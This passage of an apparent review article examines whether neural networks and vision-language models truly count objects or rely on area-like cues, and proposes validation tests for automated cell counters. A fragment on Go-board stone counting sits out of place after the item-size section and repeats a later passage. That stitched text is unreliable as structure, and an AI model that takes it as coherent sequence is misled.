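where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the matrix. At 0 degrees, the number line lies within the proportion plane. At 90 degrees, the two are perpendicular, so a change along one leaves the position along the other unchanged.

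Training increased AlexNet's angle from 5.8 to 31.6 degrees. A fraction $\sin\theta$ of each step along the number line points out of the proportion plane, so that fraction grew from 10 to 52 per cent. A linear classifier can in principle separate two quantities at any angle above zero, but when the angle is small, the signal that distinguishes them is also small, and random variation can hide it.

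*Overlap* measures how much the responses to different kinds of picture mix. Cho and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped cloud to the responses for each combination of number and proportion. They then compared every pair of clouds using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 for completely separate clouds and 1 for identical ones. In one dimension, for two clouds with the same standard deviation $s$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, it is

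$$e^{-d^2/(8s^2)}.$$

The overlap is 0.61 for clouds two standard deviations apart and 0.14 for clouds four apart. Training reduced AlexNet's average overlap from 0.28 to 0.08. All 12 network designs had a larger angle and less overlap after training.

### Accurate decoding without independence

These changes happened together during training, so Cho and colleagues altered each one separately to see its effect. They edited only the recorded activity of 12 trained networks, leaving the pictures and the networks' weights unchanged.

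The researchers shifted the angle by up to 15 degrees in either direction by smoothly deforming the space of responses, while keeping the overlap nearly constant. They changed the overlap by moving each response towards or away from the centre of its cloud, multiplying the spread by a factor between 0.25 and 4. The centres stayed in place, so the angle did not change.

After each edit, the researchers trained new linear classifiers, known as *linear probes*, to recover number and proportion, and measured their accuracy. They then removed all variation in the proportion subspace and tested the number probe again without retraining it. If its errors increased, it had been relying on activity that also carried information about proportion. They tested the proportion probe the same way, by removing the number subspace.

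| Change to the activity | Accuracy of new classifiers | Harm from removing the other quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Larger angle | Almost unchanged | Less |
| More overlap | Lower | More |

So changing the angle altered how much the classifiers depended on shared activity but hardly affected their accuracy. If a probe is accurate, number is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activity, but the network may not represent number independently of other quantities.

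If a classifier measured only position along the number line, removing everything in the proportion plane would leave it with a share $\sin^2\theta$ of its signal, where $\theta$ is the angle between the line and the plane. That share is 1 per cent at AlexNet's untrained angle and 27 per cent at its trained angle. The classifiers in the experiment could also use other directions, so they did not have to lose this much.

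In the untrained AlexNet, the number classifier's average error was 1.85 dots, and removing the proportion plane added 3.22. In the trained network, the error was 1.27, and the removal added 1.97. After training, the number classifier therefore depended less on activity shared with proportion, but still depended on it heavily. The reverse test didn't show the same improvement, since removing the number line increased the proportion classifier's error by 0.26 steps before training and 0.34 after, where each step is a sixth.

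Angle and overlap don't fully explain performance either. A version of AlexNet trained on random noise had an angle of only 1.6 degrees and an overlap of 0.56, yet it got 72.5 per cent of the conflicting pairs right in the proportion task. It scored just 52.3 per cent when number and proportion agreed, though, so its representation of proportion was not better overall. So a score on conflicting pairs alone can be misleading.

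Cho and colleagues checked whether simpler visual features could explain the benefit of training. Training increased the angle and reduced the overlap in separate stimulus sets that controlled dot size, total area or the extent of the array. They also trained a number classifier on the original pictures and tested it, without retraining, on new pictures in which total area rose with number, stayed balanced or fell. The classifier was more accurate with the trained network in all three cases.

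The last test directly addresses the area problem, because a classifier that used only total area would give wrong answers when area fell as number rose. But a trained network could be more accurate than an untrained one and still be affected by area. Total outline length could also help, since for equal circles it keeps rising with number unless total area falls at least as fast as $1/N$. A more direct test would measure the angle between the number and area subspaces, and then remove the area subspace.

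### Item size and limited capacity

*A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* suggests that one reason a network may mix number with item size is that it has too little room to store both. The researchers trained networks to compress and reconstruct 50,000 pictures of 1 to 50 black squares, without giving them the number of squares. They varied how much information the compressed code could hold, from 50 to 5,000 *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimate that recording the position and size of every square in the most crowded pictures takes about 511 nats.

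They then trained a linear readout to estimate the number of squares from the code. With the 5,000-nat network, the readout's average error was 1.71 squares on pictures like those in training. On new pictures with squares of a fixed size, the error ranged from 1.76 to 2.65, depending on that size. The main directions of variation in the code also partly separated number from item size.

With the 50-nat network, the average error was 5.08 even on familiar kinds of picture, and the readout failed when the squares were very small. In a separate comparison task that used DeWind's axes, Size had more influence on the low-capacity networks than on people, while the influence of Spacing did not depend on capacity.

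These results show that limited capacity makes a network depend more on size-related cues, but they don't show which cue it uses. The largest squares had 25 times the area and 5 times the outline length of the smallest, so the change in size would affect a network that followed either. Giving the 50-nat network the correct counts during training reduced its average error only to 3.70. The researchers therefore attribute its poor performance mainly to limited capacity rather than the lack of labels.

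The task was to count the black stones on a Go board, a grid with 361 positions. The boards also held white stones, and the numbers of black and white stones differed by up to 30.

The white stones make the total area of the stones an unreliable cue. A board with 20 black and 10 white stones has the same total area as one with 12 black and 18 white, but the correct counts of black stones are 20 and 12. However, all the stones are the same size, so the area of the black stones is still exactly proportional to their number, and a model could use that area instead of counting.

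When the model was wrong, it tended to answer 49, a small number such as 5 or 6, or nothing at all. A person who lost count of 75 stones would more likely say 72 or 77.

A test that didn't require naming a number gave a different result. Given a board and a string of characters, a model had to say whether the number of black stones matched the number of characters.

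## Testing vision-language models with controlled images

A *vision-language model* takes pictures and text and answers in text. A vision network cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a *token*. A language model then processes these tokens together with a question, such as how many objects the picture shows, and writes an answer. It can give a wrong number for reasons that have nothing to do with area:

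- *Naming*: the model's activity distinguishes the objects, but the model writes the wrong number.
- *Tracking*: the model skips an object or counts one twice.
- *Prior knowledge*: the model gives the usual number, such as four legs for a cat that has three in the picture.

If a model relied on area instead, its answers would change with area even when the number of objects stayed the same.

Experimenters have less control over vision-language models than over small classifiers. Kajić and Nematzadeh chose every training picture, so they knew which cues their networks could have learned. Companies train vision-language models on vast collections that outsiders can't change, so most experiments vary only the test pictures.

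### Holding total area constant

In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with downloadable weights on 10,800 generated pictures. Each picture shows between 1 and 100 apples, butterflies or human figures on a white canvas of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The models chose from 12 possible numbers, so random guessing would be right 8.3 per cent of the time.

In the baseline pictures, every object has an area of 2,500 pixels (50 × 50), so total area grows with the number of objects. A second condition fixes the total area at 250,000 pixels, and a third keeps the perimeter of the convex hull roughly constant. The other three conditions keep the baseline positions and sizes but remove first the objects' texture, then their shape, then their colour.

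Four of the models were right 71 to 84 per cent of the time overall, while the other three (CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3-1B) were right only 16 to 27 per cent of the time. The table gives the average accuracy of each group.

| Condition | Four stronger models | Three weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Fixed total area | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Fixed convex hull | 77.7% | 20.9% |
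| Without texture | 72.1% | 18.2% |
| Without texture or shape | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Without texture, shape or colour | 80.9% | 17.8% |

A model that relied on total area should do worse when total area stops varying. Both groups did better, and the weaker models improved by 12 percentage points.

The size of the errors is also evidence against an area rule. A model that converted area to number at the baseline rate would answer "100" for every fixed-area picture, because 250,000 pixels is the area of 100 baseline objects. Its wrong answers would be off by an average of 23 times the true number. The weaker models' wrong answers were off by only 1.3 times the true number, compared with 2.9 times in the baseline.

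This doesn't mean that removing the area cue helped the models to count. Fixing the total area also made most of the objects bigger:

| Number of objects | 1 | 4 | 11 | 29 | 46 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: total area | 2,500 | 10,000 | 27,500 | 72,500 | 115,000 | 250,000 |
| Baseline: side of a square with one object's area | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed total area: side of a square with one object's area | 500 | 250 | 151 | 93 | 74 | 50 |

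Objects in the baseline and fixed-area conditions are the same size only when there are 100 of them. With fewer objects, the fixed-area ones are larger and may be easier to see. CLIP, for example, divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into patches 32 pixels wide. Once a test picture is shrunk to fit, a baseline object is about 11 pixels wide and fills only 12 per cent of a patch's area.

Object size is now also a cue to number, because each object's area is 250,000 divided by the number of objects. A model could use this cue without special training if, for example, it tends to answer "1" when a single object dominates the picture. Showing 1 to 11 objects, all 150 pixels wide, would be one way to separate these explanations. Total area would again rise with number, but the size of each object would no longer reveal how many there are. If accuracy stayed high, better visibility would be the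 likelier reason for the improvement.

Visibility can't explain the whole gap between the two groups, because InternVL3-1B scored 15.6 per cent and InternVL3-8B scored 77.2 per cent with the same input image size.

### Rough estimates and early signals

The stronger models' high scores may reflect estimation rather than counting. The larger answer options are far apart (18, 29, 46, 74 and 100), so a rough estimate is often enough to pick the right one. Suppose an observer estimates with a Weber fraction of 0.18, the human value that Adriano and Vande Velde use, and chooses the nearest option on a logarithmic scale. If the errors on that scale are normally distributed, this observer would be right about 73 per cent of the time for 5 to 18 objects and 78 per cent for 29 to 100.

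The stronger models were right 86 per cent of the time in the lower range and 52 per cent in the upper range. They did better than such an estimator on moderate numbers but worse on large ones, which they tended to underestimate.

Fu and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover the number of objects from the models' internal activity. The probes succeeded from the early layers of the vision network onwards in both weak and strong models. The two groups differed mainly in the later layers of the language model, where the signal faded in the weaker models. Fu and colleagues therefore link the performance gap to how models turn visual information into text.

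That conclusion is plausible, but the probes don't show that the early signal represents number. Fu and colleagues trained them on dots with the baseline sizes, so total area was exactly proportional to number. Some probes also used the average of all patch tokens. If a token's activity rises with the share of its patch that a dot covers, this average rises with total area, and a probe could recover the number without any information about separate objects.

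### Go boards with distractor stones

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) controlled the training as well by building their own small model. The model had to count the black stones on a Go board, which has 361 positions. The boards also held white stones, and the numbers of black and white stones differed by up to 30.

The white stones make total stone area an unreliable cue. A board with 20 black and 10 white stones has the same total area as one with 12 black and 18 white, but the correct counts of black stones are 20 and 12. However, all the stones are the same size, so the area of the black stones alone is exactly proportional to their number, and a model could succeed by measuring that area.

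Pang and colleagues first trained the model to count characters in text, up to 99. They then trained it to count black stones in pictures, but only up to 49, while continuing the text training. The model had therefore learned to write the numbers from 50 to 99, but never as the count for a picture.

The model counted black stones on a board with 100 per cent accuracy up to 49 stones and zero accuracy above that, although it still counted up to 99 characters perfectly. When it failed, it mostly answered 49 or a small number such as 5 or 6, or gave no answer. A person who lost track while counting 75 stones would more likely give a nearby number, such as 72 or 77.

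A test that didn't require naming a number gave a different result. The model was given a board and a string of characters and had to say whether the number of black stones matched the number of characters. It had been trained on boards with up to 49 stones, but its accuracy stayed above 70 per cent well beyond that range, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the model had some information about larger quantities. The result is evidence that this information was precise only if the unequal pairs were close in number, since a rough estimate is enough to tell 60 from 90.

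Pang and colleagues conclude that the model fails at the last step, when it has to connect a visual quantity to a number word. They also found that, in 74 per cent of cases, the parts of the language model most important for counting stones did not overlap with those most important for counting characters. The evidence for this failure is good, but it doesn't show which visual quantity the model failed to connect to a number word. A model that measured black area and had only learned number words for the areas of up to 49 stones would fail in the same way.

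### A probe that leaves the adding to the experimenter

To check whether the vision network still distinguished the stones on crowded boards, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe on individual tokens. Each stone is the size of one patch, so each token corresponds to one position on the board. The probe $f$ outputs 1 if it detects a black stone at that position and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers then added up its outputs for all 361 tokens $z_i$:

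$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i).$$

The "hidden number", $N_H$, matched the true number of stones almost perfectly up to 120, even though the probe was trained only on boards with up to 49.

This result shows that the network keeps information about each stone, even on crowded boards. The experimenters' program does the addition, so the result doesn't show that the network computes the number of stones. A program that checked each square of the original picture for black pixels could produce the same total. It isn't surprising that the probe works beyond its training range, because detecting a black stone at one position is not much harder with 120 stones on the board than with 12.

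### Masking stones to change the answer

A masking experiment gives stronger evidence. Pang and colleagues used the probe to find the tokens of $k$ black stones, then prevented the model from using those tokens when it produced its answer. If the model's count depends on them, its answer should fall by exactly $k$. For example, with 30 black stones and three masked, it should answer "27".

For boards within the trained range, this happened almost every time when Pang and colleagues masked one, two or three stones. The success rate fell slightly at four stones and more clearly at five, where the paper reports it as both 77.2 and 73.25 per cent. They suggest that masking so many tokens disturbs how the model distributes its attention among the rest.

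A probe can find information that the model never uses. For instance, the model could estimate the amount of black from a summary stored elsewhere in its activity. The probe would still find every stone, but masking a few stone tokens would leave the answer unchanged. Masking also tests the model's own answer, whereas Cho and colleagues edited network activity to test classifiers they had trained themselves. The prediction is also specific, since a general disturbance would be unlikely to lower the answer by exactly one, two or three.

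The result would be even more convincing if the researchers also showed that masking white stones or empty positions doesn't change the answer. The experiment also can't separate number from black area, because masking a token removes both a stone and its black area. Using larger stones that each cover four patches could separate the two. Masking all four patches of one stone should lower the answer by one if the model counts stones, and by about four if it measures black area in units of one patch.

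Pang and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model from Alibaba, on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy dropped above five black stones and was close to zero at 15. The summed probe was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, so this model also keeps information about individual stones that its answers don't reflect. Unlike the small model's wrong answers, Qwen3-VL's were scattered widely above and below the true number, as in rough estimation. Pang and colleagues did the masking experiment only on the small model, so there is no equally direct evidence of what Qwen3-VL's answers depend on.

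### From three dots to 150

The range over which models count exactly varies widely. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on black dots, photographs with 2 to 10 objects, and crowded photographs with 8 to 80. They defined a model's counting range as the largest number up to which it answers exactly at least 80 per cent of the time, according to a fitted curve that cannot rise as the number of objects increases.

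The table shows each model's range and its accuracy when the researchers simply asked for a number. The accuracy figures come from 50 dot pictures, 90 photographs with few objects and 100 crowded ones.

| Model | Counting range (dots) | Up to 60 dots | 2–10 objects in photographs | 8–80 objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96% | 92% | 51% |
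| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72% | 74% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48% | 66% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 36% | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48% | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52% | 62% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54% | 59% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 66% | 74% | 22% |

Some of the ranges are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval is 3 to 20 for Grok 4.20 and 50 to 200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.20 had higher overall accuracy on dots than several models with longer ranges.

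Gemini 3.7 Flash's perfect score also comes from the smaller test. It was right on 97.1 per cent of all 272 dot pictures and 48.5 per cent of all 200 crowded photographs. Its accuracy on the photographs fell from 70 per cent for 8 to 15 objects to 22.5 per cent for 61 to 80. The number of objects alone can't explain this drop, since the model handled 60 dots well. Objects in photographs can also overlap, vary in appearance and have unclear edges.

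### Could the models be measuring the dots' area?

The main dot pictures can't show whether a model tracks number, area or circumference, because every dot has a radius of 14 pixels, which makes total area and total circumference proportional to number. Jia and colleagues also made 12 pictures of 20, 40 or 60 dots with a radius of 6 pixels. Sixty of these small dots have about the same total area as 11 of the large ones, and about the same total circumference as 26.

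A model that converted total area to number at a fixed rate that suited the large dots would undercount the small dots by 33 on average. With circumference, it would undercount them by 23. Jia and colleagues ran five of the models on all 12 pictures, and the average errors ranged from 0 to 6.6, so these models cannot have relied only on total area or only on total circumference. Dot size still affected some models' answers, and Qwen3-VL-32B gave no exact answers for the small dots.

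Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly counted all the small dots and the shapes in all 16 pictures that mixed circles, squares and triangles. The ratio of squared outline length to area, which gives the right number for equal discs, would overcount an even mixture of these shapes by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. The model must therefore be using something better than these simple combinations of area and outline.

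Gemini 3.7 Flash may be working through the dots step by step. It produces hidden reasoning text before it answers, typically 480 tokens and about 3,100 for pictures of 150 dots. When the researchers asked it to reason openly about 80 or more dots, it tallied them row by row in 6 of 30 replies and was right every time. In the other 24, it added up estimates for each region and was right 8 times.

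### Auditing a model's marks

A wrong total doesn't reveal whether a model skipped some objects or counted others twice. Jia and colleagues therefore had the models mark each object as they counted:

1. The model gives the coordinates of the objects it finds.
2. A program draws a numbered tag at each point and returns the picture. The program doesn't detect objects itself.
3. The model adds more tags or gives its answer. It can use up to six such rounds.
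4. A second program compares the tags with the objects' known positions. It pairs each tag with at most one object, keeps the total distance as small as possible, and rejects pairs that are too far apart (usually more than half the typical distance between neighbouring objects).

An object without a tag is an omission. An extra tag close to an object that already has one is a duplicate, and an extra tag far from every object is a phantom, or invented object. The number of tags is therefore

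$$\text{tags} = \text{objects} - \text{omissions} + \text{duplicates} + \text{phantoms}.$$

The audit can find mistakes behind a correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "46" for a photograph of 46 logs, but it had skipped two logs, tagged one twice and tagged one spot where there was no log.

In the crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 28.7% of objects and double-tagged 1.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite skipped 38.1% and double-tagged 4.4%. For models that point accurately, the main tracking error was missing objects.

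The audit is less informative about counting when a model points inaccurately. It scores a tag that lands too far from its object as both an omission and a phantom, even if the model meant to mark that object. GPT-5 mini's tags that matched an object were still off by about 4 per cent of the picture's side, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's error was about 0.16 per cent. The audit recorded GPT-5 mini as omitting 79 of every 100 objects.

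A model could also arrive at a number first and then draw that many tags. To test this, the researchers secretly removed one correct tag before returning the picture. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it in 84 per cent of cases, and its final answer matched the number of visible tags equally often. GPT-5 mini replaced it in only 33 per cent of cases. Like masking, this test shows how a model responds when something it may depend on is changed, so it gives better evidence than a correlation between tags and answers.

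However, marking rarely made the models more accurate. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on the crowded photographs fell from 52 to 45 per cent, though a difference of this size could be chance. The number of tags also often differed from the same model's answer without marking. On crowded photographs, the two agreed in only 10 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The audit therefore describes how a model counts with tags, which may not be how it counts without them.

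### Errors of knowledge and identity

Other tests isolate failures in which area plays no obvious part. Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026), in *HoloCount*, used 2,480 questions to score different kinds of counting separately. Two models show how little one ability predicts another:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Count densely packed symbols | 49.0% | 0.0% |
| Count parts of an unusual object, such as a lobster with one claw | 73.6% | 37.4% |
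| Answer "zero" when the object is absent | 55.2% | 96.4% |

A model that counts two claws on a one-clawed lobster is relying on prior knowledge, and measuring the claws' area more precisely wouldn't correct the error. Reporting an absent object is a different mistake. Averaging the results of the three tasks would hide the fact that the model that is better at counting dense symbols is much worse at answering "zero".

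*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on photographs with mirrors and glass, where the number of things visible can differ from the number present. One photograph shows four cats and a reflection of one of them, so five cats are visible but only four are present. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall score, but it correctly answered every question about a type of object in a picture in only 13.4 per cent of cases. Five people averaged 96.0 per cent. The models were generally better at counting what was visible than at working out which images showed the same object.

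Part of that difficulty depends on how researchers ask the questions. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B all the questions about a type of object at once, the share of question sets it answered entirely correctly rose from 7.4 to 24.0 per cent. The pictures were the same, so what the model could extract from them cannot fully explain the lower score.

A model can read a picture correctly and still answer a question about it incorrectly. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on questions about diagrams. In 115 of its 144 errors, the model had transcribed the drawing exactly, so most of its mistakes came after it had extracted the contents of the picture.

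Average error can hide occasional large mistakes too. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) compares models that write a number with image generators that mark the objects first. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest average error, 4.4 objects, compared with 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.6 for GPT-5.4. The best image generator, Nano Banana 2, had an average error of 7.3. But its root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 15.5, lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash's 23.7, probably because models that write a number are sometimes far off in very crowded scenes.

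These scores apply only to the models tested, and newer models may score higher. The most recent models tested include GPT-6 Astra, which was given only the mirror and glass test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was given only the diagram test. Neither test varied the objects' area independently of their number, so the results don't show how much either model's answers depend on area.

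## What a network should pass before its counts are relied on

Whether a network counts objects or measures their area matters most when someone acts on its numbers. For example, a laboratory might use a network to count cells after a drug treatment, and a drug can change the size of cells as well as their number. High accuracy on familiar images doesn't show how the network would respond to a change in cell size, so the laboratory needs harder tests.

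### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What it can rule out | A rule that passes without counting |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the same kind as the training images | Memorised answers | Total area |
| Images with matched total area | Total area alone | Total perimeter, if the task is only to say which image has more objects |
| Several sets, each matched on a different cue | Each of those cues alone | Squared perimeter divided by area |
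| Images where the cues conflict with number | Mixtures in which those cues can outweigh number | Density multiplied by the area the objects are spread over |
| Adding, removing or joining one object | Rules whose answer depends on the size of that object | Total curvature of the outlines, if no object has a hole |

A network that mixes number with area can pass a test with matched area, because only number differs between the images. For example, a rule that multiplies the number of cells by the square root of their total area ranks area-matched images correctly. But if 30 cells have twice the total area of 40 others, the rule ranks the 30 cells higher, since 30 × √2 is about 42. Tests with conflicting cues also make failures easier to interpret, as with the inverted curves that Kajić and Nematzadeh found.

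Removing one object should lower the count by exactly one, whatever the object's size. This test works only if the objects differ in size, unlike the stones in Pang and colleagues' masking experiment.

When objects are joined, the correct answer depends on what the network is meant to count. A network that counts separate pieces should lower its answer, but one that counts cells should not, because two touching cells are still two cells. The curvature sum would wrongly count them as one. It would also count a cell stained only around its edge as zero, because the cell looks like a ring.

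A network that passes a strong test should also pass the weaker ones, because it could respond correctly to the removal of one cell from a sparse image and still rely on area in crowded images.

### A test plan for a cell counter

Suppose a laboratory trains a network on images of 10 to 100 round, stained cells, each with a radius of 10 pixels. Because the cells are all the same size, the network could learn to get the count by dividing the total stained area by 314 pixels, the area of one cell. It could also divide the total perimeter by 63 pixels, the perimeter of one cell, or divide the square of the total perimeter by 4π times the total area.

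NIST's *Evaluating the Quality of Cell Counting Methods* describes a check in which a laboratory dilutes a sample by known amounts and sees whether the counts fall in proportion. All three rules would pass, because half as many cells of the same size have half the area and half the perimeter. (NIST, the US standards institute, notes that proportionality doesn't establish accuracy.)

The laboratory therefore needs images in which cell size also varies. The table shows the result each rule would give if the cells don't overlap.

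| Test image | Area rule | Perimeter rule | Perimeter²/area rule | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cells of radius 10, as in training | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 cells of radius 14 | 78 | 56 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 cells of radius 14.1 (area matched to the first image) | 40 | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 cells of radius 20 (perimeter matched to the first image) | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 cells of radius 14 (cues in conflict) | 59 | 42 | 30 | 30 |
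| 20 cells of radius 5 and 20 of radius 15 | 50 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| The mixed image without one large cell | 47.8 | 38.5 | 31.0 | 39 |
| The mixed image without one small cell | 49.8 | 39.5 | 31.4 | 39 |

The number of images the laboratory needs depends on how much the network's answers vary. Suppose they vary around a rule's prediction with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the predictions of two rules differ by $d$. For the average of $n$ answers to fall on the correct side of the midpoint with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the laboratory needs

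$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 3.09\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2.$$

With a standard deviation of 5 cells, seven images of 30 enlarged cells are enough to tell a true count of 30 from the perimeter rule's 42. The area rule's 59 is even easier to detect.

Removing one small cell is a much finer test, because a true count falls by 1 and the perimeter rule's answer by 0.5. If the laboratory compared unrelated images with and without the extra cell, it would need about 7,600 pairs. Editing the cell out of the same image cancels most of the network's error, so about 150 pairs are enough if the change in the answer has a standard deviation of one cell.

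The network may also follow a mixture of rules. To measure this, the laboratory can enlarge every cell in an image from radius 10 to radius 14 and calculate

$$p = \frac{\ln(\text{answer after}/\text{answer before})}{\ln 1.4}.$$

The exponent $p$, which describes how the network's count changes with the width of the objects, is 0 for a true count, 1 for the perimeter rule and 2 for the area rule. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts in a pair of images has a standard deviation of 0.1, 34 pairs determine the average $p$ to within about 0.1. If a drug made cells 20 per cent wider, a network with a $p$ of 0.1 would overcount them by less than 2 per cent, while one that followed the area rule would overcount them by 44 per cent.

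Two controls help interpret the results. The first is to move a cell to an empty part of the image with the same editing tool. This leaves the number, area and perimeter unchanged, so a different count would mean that the editing itself affects the network. The second is to show images that contain stained debris but no cells, where the count should be zero.

### Counting systems that relied on something else

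Researchers have mistaken cell growth for cell multiplication in drug experiments. Large screens test cancer drugs on hundreds of cell lines, and many estimate the number of cells from the amount of ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy. In *The search for CDK4/6 inhibitor biomarkers has been hampered by inappropriate proliferation*, Foy, Lew and Saurin (2024) examined this method with palbociclib, a breast cancer drug that stops cells from dividing but lets them keep growing.

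They treated eight cell lines for up to four days. A DNA-based method detected that the cells had stopped multiplying, but the ATP method did not. Adding a second drug that prevented the growth made the ATP method more accurate, which supports cell growth as the explanation. The ATP method worked for three lymphoma lines that stopped dividing without growing. This probably explains why earlier screens had found blood cancers to be the most sensitive to the drug.

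*The potent and selective cyclin-dependent kinases 4 and 6 inhibitor ribociclib (LEE011)* describes a similar problem with a related drug. The drug enlarged the cells of three melanoma lines, and its developers suggest that the extra ATP per cell hid the fall in cell number.

These screens didn't use image classifiers, but a network that estimates cell number from area would be open to the same error. *GanglionNet* (2020) estimates cell number from area by design. A neural network marks the ganglion cells in a tissue image, and a program divides the number of marked pixels by the average number per cell. The program uses a different average for each of two sample types, and for one type it also subtracts one or two cells when the marked region is large.

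Wildlife surveys use area to estimate penguin numbers because satellite images are too coarse to show individual birds. Fretwell, LaRue and colleagues (2012), in *An Emperor Penguin Population Estimate*, measured the area that the birds covered and used counts from 11 sites to convert it into a number of birds. Winterl, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Remote sensing of emperor penguin abundance and breeding success*, show how unstable the relation between area and number can be, because penguins huddle in cold weather and spread out when it is warmer. On a single day in October 2014, the density of one colony ranged from 0.20 to 2.41 birds per square metre.

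Some surveys have assumed a constant density of 0.93. A colony of 5,000 birds would then be estimated at about 23,000 at that day's lowest density and 1,900 at its highest. Winterl and colleagues therefore predicted density from temperature, wind, sunshine and humidity, using 538 measurements of colony area and number. With this correction, their estimates of the number of birds were off by 11 per cent on average.

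Crowd counters can also mistake parts of the background for people. Modolo, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the impact of mistakes on background regions in crowd counting*, measured these errors on five datasets. They defined background as everything outside a region twice the size of each head, and found that errors there made up 18 to 49 per cent of the total. They also tested networks on 1,468 images without any people. The average count ranged from 3.2 to 45.1, depending on the dataset used for training. Foliage, stones and other things that resemble crowds often caused these errors.

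False counts can make a network look more accurate by offsetting the people it has missed. On one dataset, the average error was 5.0 people in the background and 10.7 in the foreground, but only 9.1 for the whole image. Modolo and colleagues reduced the background error by 10 to 83 per cent by training part of the network to separate people from background. A newer crowd counter, *DCA-MoE* (2026), produced counts close to zero for an empty classroom and a stadium corner, although two images are not much evidence.

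In *Does it Really Count?*, Pacini, Ciampi and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems that count whatever type of object a text prompt names. They asked for objects that were not in the picture, and for one type of object when the picture contained several. Several systems that did well on standard measures often counted the wrong objects. Given a picture with blueberries and no cigarettes, one system counted more cigarettes than blueberries.

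A system can produce correct counts while confusing one kind of object with another. If a picture shows three apples and three pears, a system that mistakes each fruit for the other still outputs three for each. Pacini and colleagues therefore divide each picture into four parts and compare the predicted and true counts in each part.

In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks For Regression In Leaf Counting*, Dobrescu, Giuffrida and Tsaftaris edited individual leaves in plant images. Their network's count for a nine-leaf plant rose from 9 to 10 when they added a leaf. On another plant, the count fell from 13 to 12 when they covered a leaf with a black box. Replacing the centres of several leaves with soil left the count at 9, which is evidence that the network did not rely on total leaf area alone.

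In Dobrescu and colleagues' analysis, the pixels that influenced the network's answers were mainly at the edges of the leaves. A network that measured perimeter would also change its answer when a leaf was added or hidden, and they did not vary leaf size to test for this. But the soil-filled holes had edges too, so a rule that added up every edge should have given a higher answer. Each edit was made to a single image, so the edits don't show how often the network responds correctly.

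### When an area rule is good enough

An area rule is acceptable if the area per object stays nearly constant wherever people use the counter. Some cell cultures meet this condition. *The Use of Multidimensional Image-Based Analysis to Accurately Monitor Cell Growth* reports a linear relation between covered area and manual counts from 200 to 1,200 cells per grid. *Metabolic profiling of cancer cells reveals genome-wide crosstalk between transcriptional regulators* estimates cell numbers by dividing the covered area by a characteristic cell size, which the researchers measured separately for each cell line. The method doesn't harm the cells, so the researchers could repeat the measurement every 1.5 hours.

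*Simple quantitation and spatial characterization of label free cellular images* also uses cell size to estimate the number of cells. The researchers checked the estimates against counts of stained nuclei and found rank correlations of 0.957 and 0.963 for two cell types. However, they measured cell size separately for each type and each density, so these results don't show that a single fixed size would have worked.

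Crowding alone can change the size of cells. In *A Novel Validation Algorithm Allows for Automated Cell Tracking*, the average area of adult stem cells fell as their density rose. A rule based on the size of cells in a sparse dish would therefore undercount the cells in a crowded one.

The area of a round cell grows with the square of its radius, so a 5 per cent change in radius shifts an area-based count by about 10 per cent. If a drug halves the number of cells but increases their radius by 41 per cent, the total area stays the same and the drug appears to have no effect.

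Instruments that estimate the number of bacteria from how cloudy a liquid is have the same problem. In *Inferring bacterial cell size dynamics across media conditions*, the cloudiness rose during the first hour and a half mainly because the cells grew larger. *General calibration of microbial growth in microplate readers* found that an antibiotic that makes bacteria grow into long filaments considerably changes the relation between cloudiness and number. A laboratory that compares treated with untreated cells should therefore check cell size under each treatment, not just once on untreated cells.

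### Does a failed test show a missing ability?

A network can also fail without relying on area. *HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (2026) tested crowd counters on 148 video frames of pilgrims without retraining them. One counter's total was more than twice the true number of people, and two others' totals were 54 and 28 per cent of it. The systems transferred poorly, but the cause can't be determined from these totals.

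Such failures arguably reveal a missing concept, because the number of objects doesn't depend on what they look like. A child who can count three blocks but not three buttons hasn't fully understood "three". By the same reasoning, a network that fails whenever the circles change size has learned something other than number.

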